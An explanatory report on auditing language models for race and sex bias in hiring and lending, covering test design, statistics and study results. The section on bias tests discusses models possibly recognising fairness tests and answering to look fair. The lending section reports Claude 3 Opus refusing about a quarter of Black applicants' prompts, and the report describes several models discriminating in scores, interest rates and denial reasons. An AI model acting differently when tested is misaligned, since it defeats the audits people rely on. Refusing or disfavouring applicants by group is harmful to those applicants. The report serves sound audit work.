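In 900 pairs, both versions got the same result. These pairs provide no evidence about which version the model favours. The evidence is in the 100 *discordant* pairs, where only one version advanced. If the trait had no effect, each of these would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. *McNemar's test* measures how far the split is from even:

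(60 − 40)² ÷ (60 + 40) = 4.0

A value of 4.0 gives a p-value of about 0.046, meaning that if the trait had no effect, about 4.6% of tests would produce a split at least this uneven. This is below the usual 5% threshold, so the result is statistically significant.

If the tester ignores the pairing and treats the results as two separate samples of 1,000 applicants, the gap is still 2 percentage points, but its standard error is also about 2 points. The gap divided by its standard error, z, is therefore only about 1.0. A gap at least this large would occur by chance about a third of the time.

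When the two groups are separate samples, group A may happen to contain better candidates, which adds to the standard error. In the paired test, each candidate appears in both groups, so neither group can have better candidates. This lowers the standard error to about 1 point. A tester using separate samples would need about four times as many applications to match it.

The result is still borderline. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used a more cautious version of McNemar's test, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. Here that version would give a statistic of 3.61 and a p-value of about 0.057, just missing significance. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 4 points.

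The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent. If the 1,000 pairs came from 50 résumés with 20 name swaps each, one peculiar résumé could affect 20 results. Gao and colleagues used each job posting for four pairs, so they calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole postings. The limit was more severe in one set of tests by Young and Matthews, which used only six patient cases. Even if all six had pointed the same way, the p-value could not have gone below 0.031, which is too high to remain significant after correction for seven comparisons. The tests needed more cases, because rerunning the same six could not have lowered that minimum.

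### Names that also signal class

A model that rates Lakisha below Emily may be reacting to race, to an assumption about family income, or to both. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this by comparing each first name's callback rate with the education of mothers who gave their children that name. They found little relationship, but they studied employers two decades ago, and a language model may have learned different associations. *AgentFairBench* points out that some names signal race more strongly than others, and that Hispanic-sounding names do not isolate race.

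The usual remedy is to use several names for each group. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used 40 full names, five for each combination of race and sex, and repeated their analysis leaving out one name at a time. No single name made much difference. Using several names protects against one odd name, but if most of the Black-sounding names also suggest a lower income, averaging over them does not separate the effect of race from that of income.

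A better check is to repeat the test with another kind of signal, such as a stated race. The two tests may give different results. Young and Matthews cite a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different signals for the same group changed models' answers in only partly overlapping ways. If the results differ, the tester should report both and give more weight to the one from the signal that appears in the real files.

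### Order effects

Some systems show the model two or more candidates together, and many models favour the one listed first. In Rozado's experiment, 22 models chose the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time. If a tester always listed the man first, a model that chose at this rate would appear to favour men by 27 percentage points, even if the candidates' sex had no effect on its choices.

Rozado corrected for the order effect by presenting each pair of CVs twice, with the names swapped the second time. A model that always picks the first CV then picks the man once and the woman once, so the effect cancels out. With more than two candidates, the tester rotates them so that every group appears in every position equally often.

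Not allowing ties can also create a false result. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between equally qualified candidates, comparisons with Anglo candidates produced an impact ratio of 0.39, which would normally suggest severe discrimination. When they allowed ties, seven of their nine models rated at least 94% of pairs as equal, and the disparity disappeared. However, an employer with one interview slot has to choose. If its system lists applicants alphabetically and favours the first, it could disadvantage groups whose surnames tend to come late in the alphabet.

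Judging candidates one at a time avoids order effects but may give different results from comparing them side by side. In Lukk's study, models slightly favoured minority applicants for aid when rating them individually, but ranked some minority groups lower when comparing people side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage and did not find it. Since nobody can yet predict when the format will matter, the test should use the same format as the deployed system.

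### Wording and random variation

Measured bias can depend on the prompt, as it did in the mortgage study, so testers often try several wordings. Gaebler and colleagues produced four alternative prompts by having a model translate the original into a foreign language and back into English. The measured gaps changed only modestly. Testers should choose the alternatives before seeing any results, to avoid picking the wording that gives the most convenient result.

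A fair comparison between prompts also has to use the same applications. Vohra and Ravikiran's reworded prompts at first seemed to bias the models against Black applicants. But in that part of the study, the researchers had accidentally put Black names on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 out of 5 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. The effect disappeared when they compared the same applications.

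Models can also give different answers to the same prompt. Young and Matthews cite tests of a clinical AI agent that acted differently in 8.7% of repeat runs. The rate ranged from 2.2% for decisions about intensive care to 17.9% for decisions about controlled drugs. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation but does not reliably eliminate it.

A study that reports only how often the answer changed when the trait changed can therefore mistake noise for an effect of the trait. In the worked example, the answer changed in 10% of pairs. If it also changes in 9% of identical reruns, most of those changes are noise. Random changes favour A and B equally on average, so they don't create a consistent bias in either direction, but they make a real one harder to detect. Researchers can address this by rerunning some identical prompts, reporting how often the answers change, and averaging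 several runs of each version.

### Short prompts and realistic ones

Many studies give the model a short résumé and ask for a yes or no. A real system might add a description of the company's culture, a hiring policy and an instruction to accept only the best candidates. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that adding such details produced gaps of up to 12% between groups in models that had seemed unbiased with simpler prompts.

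*Minimal But Conditional* tried something similar, using weaker candidates, a more casual prompt and language about "culture fit", but racial and gender bias stayed very small. The two papers tested different models, so they may both be right. An employer can't learn much about its own system from either result, and would learn more by running the paired test on that system with its real prompt and documents.

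### Checking that the test can find bias

If a test finds no gap, the model may be fair, or the test may be too weak to detect one. Testers can help distinguish these cases with a *positive control*, in which they introduce an effect of known size and check that the test detects it.

*Minimal But Conditional* criticises bias studies for rarely including a positive control. Its own control confirmed that the models responded to real differences in candidates' quality. This check is useful because a model that gives every résumé 7 out of 10 will treat all groups equally without assessing any candidate. But even if a model recognises strong résumés, the test may be too small to reveal a modest racial gap. To rule that out, the tester has to plant a bias and check that the test detects it.

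One way to check that a test can detect bias is to alter the recorded answers. If 1,000 pairs show no gap, the tester could change 50 of version B's passes to rejections, and the analysis should then report a gap of about 5 percentage points. Another way is to instruct the model to favour one group, which also checks that the model recognises the signal of that group, such as a name. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) used only simulated answers, with effects planted for some traits, and its analysis correctly distinguished those traits from the rest. Simulated answers can reveal a faulty analysis but not whether a real model recognises the names.

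The planted bias should be about as small as the one the tester is worried about. Vohra and Ravikiran planted gaps of several sizes in rankings of emergency patients. They measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or 0.05 from zero. The largest ranking gap in Lukk's study was 0.067 positions, so the planted gaps alone could not show that the test would have found it.

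The tester can also calculate the smallest gap that a study would detect 80% of the time, which is about 2.8 times the standard error. For the 1,000 pairs above, this is 2.8 percentage points. If the true gap were 2 points, the test would miss it about half the time.

To support a claim of no meaningful bias, the tester needs an *equivalence test*, which means choosing in advance a gap too small to matter, then checking that the confidence interval lies entirely within it. Young and Matthews could show that differences in pain ratings were under one point out of ten. Their first set of tests also found no significant difference in decisions about strong opioids, but it could not exclude a difference of about 20 percentage points, so this finding was much weaker than the one for pain ratings.

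### Whether models behave differently in a bias test

Two résumés that are identical except for names associated with different racial groups look very much like a bias test. Several studies have examined whether this resemblance affects the results, but none has settled the question for hiring, lending or medicine.

Lukk asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among people requesting aid. When the requests were identical except for names signalling race, the median model split the money equally every time. When the people's circumstances also differed, which disguised the test, the median model split the money equally only 2% of the time, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121.

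The models may have recognised the test and tried to look fair. As Lukk notes, they may also have learned to give equal answers to prompts that resemble published bias tests, or they may simply have been right to treat identical requests equally. Part of the larger gap may be noise, because payments varied more for the disguised requests and Lukk averaged the size of the gaps regardless of direction.

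Vohra and Ravikiran asked five models what the requests were for. When given no suggested answers, the models described 89% of the obvious comparisons as tests of fairness or bias, but only 2% of the disguised ones. They also gave this description to 89% of comparisons in which the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. They ranked those candidates equally too, so the equal rankings may have nothing to do with race. More encouragingly, without suggested answers the models never gave this description when an application was shown on its own, as in many paired tests.

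Evidence from other tasks is mixed on whether models answer differently when a prompt looks like a test. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) found that prompts resembling a gender-bias test made six models use "they" more often and "he" less often, but the models were choosing pronouns, not judging applicants. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the influence of models' own values on their answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test.

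None of these experiments varied only whether a model identified its input as a test and then measured demographic bias in a hiring, lending or medical decision. For now, it seems sensible to submit each version separately, using the system's ordinary prompt, and to mix the test cases with others that differ in more than a name.

### What a paired test cannot show

Like the tool that rejects long employment gaps, a system can pass a paired test while applying a job-related requirement that fewer people in one group meet, such as experience lifting heavy loads. Testers need to compare results across groups to find that disparity, and they need evidence about the job to judge whether the requirement is justified.

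A name-swap test can also miss disparate treatment based on other proxies for race or sex. Chen and Xiao gave nine models résumés without names that listed the same language skills but different community activities and interests. The models identified the intended ethnic background about 76% of the time. A name-swap test keeps those details the same in both versions, so it can't detect any penalty for them. Gaebler and colleagues found that removing names and pronouns barely changed the impact ratios among their real applicants, and that models could still infer race and sex from what remained.

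Neither passing a paired test nor having an equal impact ratio shows that a system judges qualifications accurately. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) used résumés written so that one candidate was clearly better qualified, and found that many models could not consistently choose that candidate.

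## What tests of hiring models have found

In 2024, a test of résumé screening found a strong preference for white and male names. Most later tests used chat models, which write a reply to a prompt, and found smaller gaps that usually favoured women and minority candidates. Both the models and the tests changed over this period, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the different results.

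### The 2024 result favouring white names

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, all built on Mistral-7B, a small open model. They gave 554 résumés first names typical of Black men, Black women, white men or white women, always with the surname Williams. They then made more than three million comparisons between the résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. For each model and occupation, they tested whether one group appeared in the top 10% more often than chance would explain.

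White names had a statistically significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names had the advantage in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. Black men's names did worst, losing to white men's names in all 27 tests and to Black women's names in two-thirds of them. These percentages don't measure how large the advantages were, and with samples this big, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

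The result also depended on which names the researchers chose. In the main test, the white names were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black names, roughly matching the two groups' shares of the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan used white names that were as common as the Black ones, the pattern reversed, with Black names favored in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%.

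So the models may have been responding largely to how familiar a name was. The reversal makes the study only weak evidence that they were reacting to race itself. A system that rewards common names will still disadvantage Black applicants as a group if white applicants tend to have more common names.

### Chat models that favour women and minority candidates

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, extended their earlier audit of Texas teaching applications to 11 chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. They made eight versions of each of the 801 applications, one for every combination of four races and two sexes, and had the models rate each version from 1 to 5. The models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. In the *Supplemental Material*, the researchers converted the ratings into hiring decisions and found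 differences of a few percentage points, which were largest at the strictest cut-offs.

The researchers suspected that the models might be adapting to the school district's racial diversity. To check, they replaced the district's name with that of a mostly white district in West Virginia, but GPT-3.5 still favoured the same groups. The pattern also persisted when they left out the interview transcripts or told the model to follow the EEOC's guidelines on discrimination.

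Rozado had 22 models choose between two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, for 700 job descriptions in 70 occupations. The models picked the woman in 56.9% of 30,690 choices. All 22 models favoured women, and their combined choices favoured women in every occupation, although the gap for carpenters was too small to rule out chance. Adding a line stating each candidate's sex raised the women's share to 58.9%. When Rozado replaced the names with neutral labels and alternated which label each sex received, the preference disappeared, so the names must have caused it.

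*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* also reported gaps in the same direction, with realistic prompts producing differences of up to 12% in interview rates. All the models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, even though every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

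A gap between two groups does not show whether the model is favouring one or penalising the other. To find out which, *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names to the same résumés without them. One Gemini model gave an underqualified candidate a lower score with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name. One Claude model rated a well-qualified candidate higher with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name. Some models therefore react to the presence of any name, so a nameless résumé is not a neutral baseline.

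### Fourteen models from 2023 to 2026

The best evidence of a change over time comes from Gao and colleagues, who gave 14 models the same task. They created four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, or 24,024 pairs per model. The candidates in each pair differed only in whether their name was typically Black or typically white. The model answered yes or no to whether each candidate should get a phone interview. A similar test with 48,048 pairs compared men with women.

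In the table, the race gap is the percentage of white candidates advanced minus the percentage of Black candidates advanced, and the sex gap is the percentage of men advanced minus the percentage of women advanced. A positive gap means white candidates or men advanced at a higher rate. The share advanced is from the race test.

| Model | Released | Share advanced | Race gap | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
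| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | 52% | −0.16 | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss 120B | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
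| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | no result |
| Qwen3.5 397B | February 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

(Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, which is a year too early.)

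Of the 14 models tested, only GPT-3.5 favoured white names. Seven of the 13 later models clearly favoured Black names. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast leaned the same way, but their gaps were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four had no clear gap. Of the 12 later models with results for sex, ten favoured women, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini favoured neither sex.

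Most of these gaps are small. For comparison, human recruiters at 108 large US employers favoured white names by 1.6 percentage points in a field experiment cited by Gao and colleagues. Only one result in the table would fail the four-fifths rule. Claude 3 Haiku advanced about 22% of men and 28% of women, an impact ratio of 0.79. A preference for women or Black candidates is still a legal risk, because Title VII protects men and white applicants too.

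Gao and colleagues suggest that models first favoured white candidates, then overcorrected, and are now becoming neutral. This fits OpenAI's models, but not the others released in 2026. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the table, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. The result for GPT-5.4 mini may not hold when the model uses step-by-step reasoning, which the researchers turned off.

The evidence that an older generation of models favoured white candidates is also weak, because it comes from a single model from 2023. Gaebler and colleagues' study included Claude 2 and Claude Instant, also from 2023, yet the models in that study generally favoured minority candidates. In Gao and colleagues' data, GPT-oss advanced 13% of candidates in the race test but 45% in the sex test. Both tests used the same prompt and similar candidates, so something else must have differed between the two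 runs.

### Why the findings conflict

The sharpest conflict concerns GPT-3.5, which favoured white men in Gao and colleagues' test but women and minority candidates in Gaebler and colleagues' original audit. The two studies may have tested the same version. The audit used one from January 2024, and Gao and colleagues list theirs only as GPT-3.5 Turbo from May 2023, but providers often point an old model name to a newer version. The tasks, however, were very different. Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no on a short profile for an entry-level job, while Gaebler and colleagues asked for a written assessment and several ratings of a long teaching application.

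The type of model also matters. Developers train embedding models to find relevant documents, but they train chat models to give answers people find acceptable, which can include avoiding obvious prejudice. Wilson and Caliskan's results are therefore not simply out of date, and an employer whose software ranks résumés by similarity can't take much reassurance from tests of chat models.

Scoring candidates separately and choosing between them can also give different results. When Rozado's models rated each CV on its own, women scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher, and no individual model had a significant gap. With a gap this small, models that always picked the higher-scoring CV would have chosen women at most about 54% of the time, not 56.9%. Ties are a likely reason for the difference. Two similar CVs can both receive an 8, but a model that has to pick one may decide based on the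 name. Allowing ties removed the disparity in Chen and Xiao's study, but it may not always work, since *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* found that models did not reliably decline to choose between equally qualified candidates.

A model can favour different groups in different tasks. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. Estimates for the male versions were 0.98% to 2.82% higher on average, whether the prompt described the model as an ordinary recruiter or a senior HR expert. As an ordinary recruiter, GPT-4o mini estimated $899 more for men, although it advanced women more often in Gao and colleagues' test.

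Part of the salary gap came from wording, because the male versions used phrases such as "technical lead" and the female versions phrases such as "people manager". Keita and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 300 résumés with the same wording for both sexes. A man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. They also cite *What's in a Name?* (2024), in which models gave less favourable advice when a name suggested a woman or a member of a minority. An employer that uses one model to screen applicants and suggest salaries needs to test it on both tasks.

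Occupation may explain some of the remaining differences. All of the applicants in Gaebler and colleagues' study were applying for teaching jobs, and secondary school teaching was one of only two occupations in which any of Wilson and Caliskan's models preferred Black names. In Rozado's study, the models chose women more often in occupations where more women work, with a correlation of 0.48.

Results for one trait can also hide differences within a group. Keita and colleagues cite a study of about 361,000 résumés in which a GPT model gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones.

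### How a small score gap becomes a large selection gap

Suppose a model rates 1,000 applications from 1 to 5, once with a typically Black name and once with a typically white name, and gives only 4s and 5s:

| | Black name | White name |
|---|---|---|
| Rated 5 | 130 | 100 |
| Rated 4 | 870 | 900 |
| Average rating | 4.13 | 4.10 |

The averages differ by 0.03 points, or about a tenth of a standard deviation, which most people would consider negligible. If the employer interviews everyone rated 4 or higher, the name makes no difference. But if it interviews only those rated 5, it interviews 13% of the applications with Black names and 10% of those with white names. The impact ratio is 10 ÷ 13, or 0.77, which fails the four-fifths rule.

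A finer scale doesn't remove the problem. In the earlier bell-curve example, a stricter cut-off widened the relative gap, and the same happens if one group averages only a tenth of a standard deviation lower:

| Higher-scoring group selected | Other group selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 0.92 |
| 10% | 8.4% | 0.84 |
| 1% | 0.76% | 0.76 |

The gap in percentage points, however, shrinks from 4 to about 0.25. Two studies of the same scores can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether a stricter cut-off increases the disparity, if one reports ratios and the other percentage points.

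With real applicants, changing the cut-off can change which group is ahead. Gaebler and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 rate the original applications, without altering names. Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to receive a 5, but less likely to receive at least a 4. At a cut-off of 3, the groups were nearly equal. These estimates are imprecise, and the applicants may have differed in quality. But almost all of the 11 models had an impact ratio that could raise concerns under the four-fifths rule at some cut-off.

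### Possible causes of the reversal

There is other evidence that models have changed. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) tested 12 models on 40 job descriptions and, according to Keita and colleagues, found less bias by sex and race in recent models. The most common explanation for the change is *post-training*, in which developers further train a model that has learned to predict text so that it gives the kinds of answers they want. Gaebler and colleagues, Gao and colleagues, and Törnberg all suggest that efforts to remove bias at this stage may have gone too far.

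*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) provides the best indirect evidence. Törnberg inserted different names into 211 short biographical texts and asked 19 models yes-or-no questions about the person described. All 19 rated people with Black names as hireable more often than people with white names, by an average of 3.1 percentage points. But 18 of the 19 rated people with Black names as self-disciplined less often, by an average of 6 points.

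In a second experiment, Törnberg wrote the same self-introductions in standard American English and in African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar. All 19 models judged the person hireable less often when the text was in dialect, by about 30 percentage points on average. Researchers have tested for bias by swapping names on résumés for decades, so bias based on names is the form developers are most likely to look for and correct. Törnberg's results are what one would expect if developers had corrected that bias and done little about other forms.

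Some of the penalty in the dialect experiment may be for informality rather than for an association with Black speakers, because the experiment included no informal writing by white speakers. It also used only 15 pairs of introductions. Résumés contain little dialect, so the finding matters more for systems that assess interview transcripts or chat messages.

Gao and colleagues offer a different argument for post-training as the cause. They report that models favouring Black names tend to favour women too, as expected if the same training caused both. Their figures barely support this. Across the 13 models with both results, the correlation is only about 0.3, and without GPT-3.5 it falls to roughly zero. Claude 3 Haiku strongly favoured women but had no clear racial gap, while Llama 3.1 8B had the largest racial gap and only a modest one for sex. Meta's larger Llama 3.3 70B had almost no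 racial gap, so a developer's general approach to post-training can't be the whole explanation either.

The obvious experiment would be to give the same résumés to a model before and after post-training. None of these three teams did this, although developers of open models often publish both versions. Post-training is still the most likely cause, mainly because that is when developers try to change how models treat different groups.

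Rozado leaves open the possibility that the text used in the models' initial training also plays a part. Women did better in his test in occupations where they make up a larger share of workers, which suggests that the models had absorbed stereotypes about who does which job. But such stereotypes would predict a preference for men in mostly male occupations, and Rozado found no occupation in which the models preferred men.

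Changes in how models are tested may explain part of the apparent reversal across the literature, since adding realistic details to a prompt produced large gaps in models that had shown almost none. But every model in Gao and colleagues' study received the same prompt, so such changes can't explain the differences within that study.

### Age and disability

Most of this research is about race and sex. Keita and colleagues cite a review of experiments published between 2005 and 2020, which found that human recruiters discriminated against older and disabled applicants at least as severely as they did by ethnicity. The class action against Workday, a maker of HR software, also includes a claim of age discrimination.

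*Minimal But Conditional* is the closest thing to a recent test of age. After accounting for how the researchers had built the résumés, it found only a modest preference for candidates who seemed more experienced, and only when the prompt was casual. This preference might help older applicants, but it is not good evidence about age. A better test would give two candidates the same relevant experience and change only a signal of age, such as the year they left school.

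The main evidence on disability comes from a 2024 experiment, described by Wilson and Caliskan, in which ChatGPT ranked résumés mentioning a disability-related award highest in only 25% of cases, even though an award should normally help. According to Keita and colleagues, the model was GPT-4, and instructions about fairness reduced the bias. None of the 2026 studies described here repeated the experiment on a newer model, so employers have little basis for assuming that the bias has gone away.

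### Evidence from a tool in use

Almost all of these results come from simulations. The Eightfold study used real applicants, but could not separate bias in the models from differences between the candidates. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* (2026) describes a much larger study of 3.4 million people who submitted 4 million applications to 150 employers. One vendor's tool assessed every application. The researchers concluded that such tools increase racial bias and repeatedly shut the same people out of jobs.

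The tool may not have been a language model, so this finding does not contradict the small gaps found in tests of chat models. But it points to a harm that those tests cannot measure. An applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects still has a fair chance with the next if employers use different screening methods, but if they all use the same tool, it may reject that applicant every time.

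## What tests of lending models have found

Most lending experiments have found that language models treat Black applicants worse than white ones, whereas most recent hiring tests have found small preferences for Black applicants. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had the largest preference for Black names in the hiring test by Gao and colleagues, but in a mortgage test it denied far more applications from neighbourhoods with many minority residents. Tests of newer models have found no clear gap in lending, though they addressed a narrower question.

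### The mortgage experiment

Bowen and colleagues took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, combining two stated races (Black or white) with three credit scores (640, 715 and 790). They assigned the scores themselves because public mortgage records omit them. In April 2024 they sent all 6,000 versions to GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's most advanced models.

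The model recommended approval for 96% of white applicants and 87% of Black applicants, a gap of 8.5 percentage points before rounding. It also quoted Black applicants interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. The impact ratio for approvals is 0.91, which passes the four-fifths rule, although the model rejected Black applicants about three times as often as white applicants.

The best-known figure from the study is that a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher to be equally likely to be approved. The researchers calculated it by comparing two effects. Raising the credit score by 61 points (one standard deviation) increased approvals by 4.3 percentage points on average, and stating that the applicant was Black reduced them by 8.5, about twice as much. By the same calculation, a Black applicant needed a score about 30 points higher to get the same interest rate.

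The 120 points are probably an overestimate, even for this model, because the calculation uses the average effect of credit scores across both races, and scores mattered much more for Black applicants. An extra 61 points raised Black applicants' approval rate by 6.7 percentage points, so about 77 extra points would have closed the average gap.

The researchers also gave the task to seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In the table, the rate gap is the average interest rate for Black applicants minus the average for white applicants.

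| Model | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Rate gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 74% | 42% | +0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 90% | 82% | +0.37 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 87% | 87% | +0.09 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 96% | 87% | +0.35 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 97% | 96% | +0.19 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 74% | +0.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | +0.07 |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 99% | +0.24 |

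All eight models quoted Black applicants higher interest rates, including the three with no clear approval gap. Testing approvals alone would have missed the disparity in Llama 3 70B, which approved nearly everyone but charged Black borrowers about a quarter of a percentage point more. Across the models, the average gap was equivalent to about 52 credit-score points for approvals and 22 for rates.

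Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer about a quarter of the prompts that described a Black applicant, even after ten attempts, but almost none that described a white applicant. The approval figures leave out these refusals. In a deployed system, a refusal could mean a delay or a manual review that white applicants would rarely face.

In July 2024 Bowen and colleagues repeated the GPT-4 Turbo experiment with the same prompt and settings. The approval gap had grown from 8.5 to 13.5 percentage points and the rate gap from 0.35 to 0.44 points, which is too large a change to be due to chance. They could not tell whether OpenAI had altered the model.

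### Which applicants faced the largest gaps

GPT-4 Turbo's racial gaps were largest for riskier loans. For applicants with a credit score of about 654, the approval gap was 13.3 percentage points and the interest rate gap was 0.47 points. On an average loan of $334,000, a Black borrower with that score would pay about $35,700 more in interest over 30 years than an otherwise identical white borrower. The approval gap was also wider for applicants with large debts relative to their income, at about 15 percentage points, and for those borrowing a large share of the property's value, at about 13 points.

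Other groups faced smaller gaps. Compared with applications that did not mention race, GPT-4 Turbo approved Hispanic applicants 1.2 percentage points less often and quoted them interest rates 0.12 points higher, while white and Asian applicants got slightly lower rates. It approved 70-year-olds 1.6 percentage points less often than 30-year-olds, at rates 0.17 points higher. There was no significant difference between men and women.

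### Race signalled indirectly

A lender is unlikely to put an applicant's race in a prompt, but the file may contain a name and address. Bowen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with names that more than 80% of survey respondents associated with one race. Applicants with Black names were approved 1.3 percentage points less often, and their interest rates were 0.10 points higher. Another version gave the city with either the highest or the lowest share of Black residents in the applicant's state. Rates were 0.06 points higher in the cities with more Black residents, with no clear difference in approvals. These gaps are much smaller than those for stated race and could partly reflect assumptions about class or local housing markets.

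Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, tested five open models on 197 simulated mortgage applicants. When the prompt stated race, every model quoted Black applicants higher rates, by 0.05 to 0.32 points on average. When the prompt instead signaled race through the applicant's university, either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, the gaps ranged from 0.01 to 0.16 points. Nearly all of Brigham Young's students are Mormon, so the university comparison may partly measure a reaction to religion.

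The results also depended heavily on how much financial information the model had. When the prompt contained only race and a credit score, the model Command R quoted Black applicants rates almost a percentage point lower. When the prompt also included income, debts and loan details, it quoted them rates 0.23 percentage points higher. A test that leaves out these details can therefore show bias in the wrong direction.

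Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report the largest proxy effects, in *Hidden in the Reasons*. They took 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had denied, all from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They paired each neighbourhood with a mostly white one of similar income in the same metropolitan area, and kept the applicant's finances the same. On average, Llama 3.1 8B denied the version from the minority neighbourhood 12 percentage points more often. The gap was 8.8 points for a version of Llama adapted for finance, 4.1 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.6 for Mistral 7B. The gap was widest for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of applications, compared with 34.0% when the same applicants appeared to live in white neighbourhoods.

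These gaps may be larger than a lender would see in practice. The prompt included the percentage of minority residents in the neighbourhood, which is a much stronger signal than an address. It also omitted the credit score, so the models had less financial information. All four models were small, and the researchers did not use the prompt format that three of them had been trained on.

### Different reasons for the same denial

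Agarwal and colleagues also asked the models to choose reasons for each denial from a standard list of nine. Even when a model denied both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for the one from the minority neighbourhood. Llama 3.1 8B cited insufficient collateral more often for that version, although the loan was the same share of the property's value in both. The finance model more often cited credit history, even though the prompt contained no information about it.

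Mistral 7B would have passed most tests of its decisions, but the reasons it gave for denials differed sharply between neighbourhoods. It gave "other" as a reason in 51% of denials for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, compared with 8% for the matched white neighbourhoods. "Other" doesn't tell applicants what to correct or dispute, such as high debts they could pay down before reapplying. US lending rules require specific reasons, so a lender that copied these answers into its denial letters could have a legal problem even if its approval rates were equal.

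### Telling the model to avoid bias

When Bowen and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias", the racial gap in approvals disappeared at every credit score. A racial gap of 0.14 points in interest rates remained, and it was largest for applicants with low scores. The instruction also lowered rates for white applicants by about 0.11 points, so it changed the model's pricing in general as well as its treatment of race.

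A second instruction, to comply with fair-lending law, removed about 70% of the approval gap but only 30% of the rate gap. It also made the model stricter with both groups, which a lender would miss by looking only at the gap between them. Approvals of white applicants fell by about 4 percentage points, and their rates rose by 0.18 points.

The researchers tested these instructions on only one model and only with race stated. Agarwal and colleagues tried three other instructions with neighbourhood as the signal, and none worked for all four models. An explicit instruction to ignore neighbourhood demographics cut Llama 3.1 8B's average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points but slightly increased Qwen's. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to act as a fair-lending examiner increased its gap to 14.1 points. Asking Qwen for fair decisions that complied with the law increased its gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points.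 Qwen also began to give "other" as a reason more often for minority neighbourhoods in all 15 combinations of state and ethnic group.

Cook and Kazinnik argue that such instructions may hide a bias without removing it, and propose changing the model's internal activity instead. An instruction is still worth trying, but a lender can find out whether it helps only by testing its own system.

### Tests of newer models

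Vohra and Ravikiran ran the best available test of newer models on consumer credit. They paired each of twelve invented credit files with 40 names and gave the applications to two open models (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3) and three closed ones (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra). The models approved 56% of the applications, which left plenty of room for a gap to appear, but the researchers found no significant difference by race or sex. Applicants with Black names scored 0.045 points higher on a five-point scale than those with white names, but this difference was no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

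The credit files came from *AgentFairBench*, whose own tests found detectable differences only in hiring. Those differences were smaller than the usual variation between repeated runs, and white men came last.

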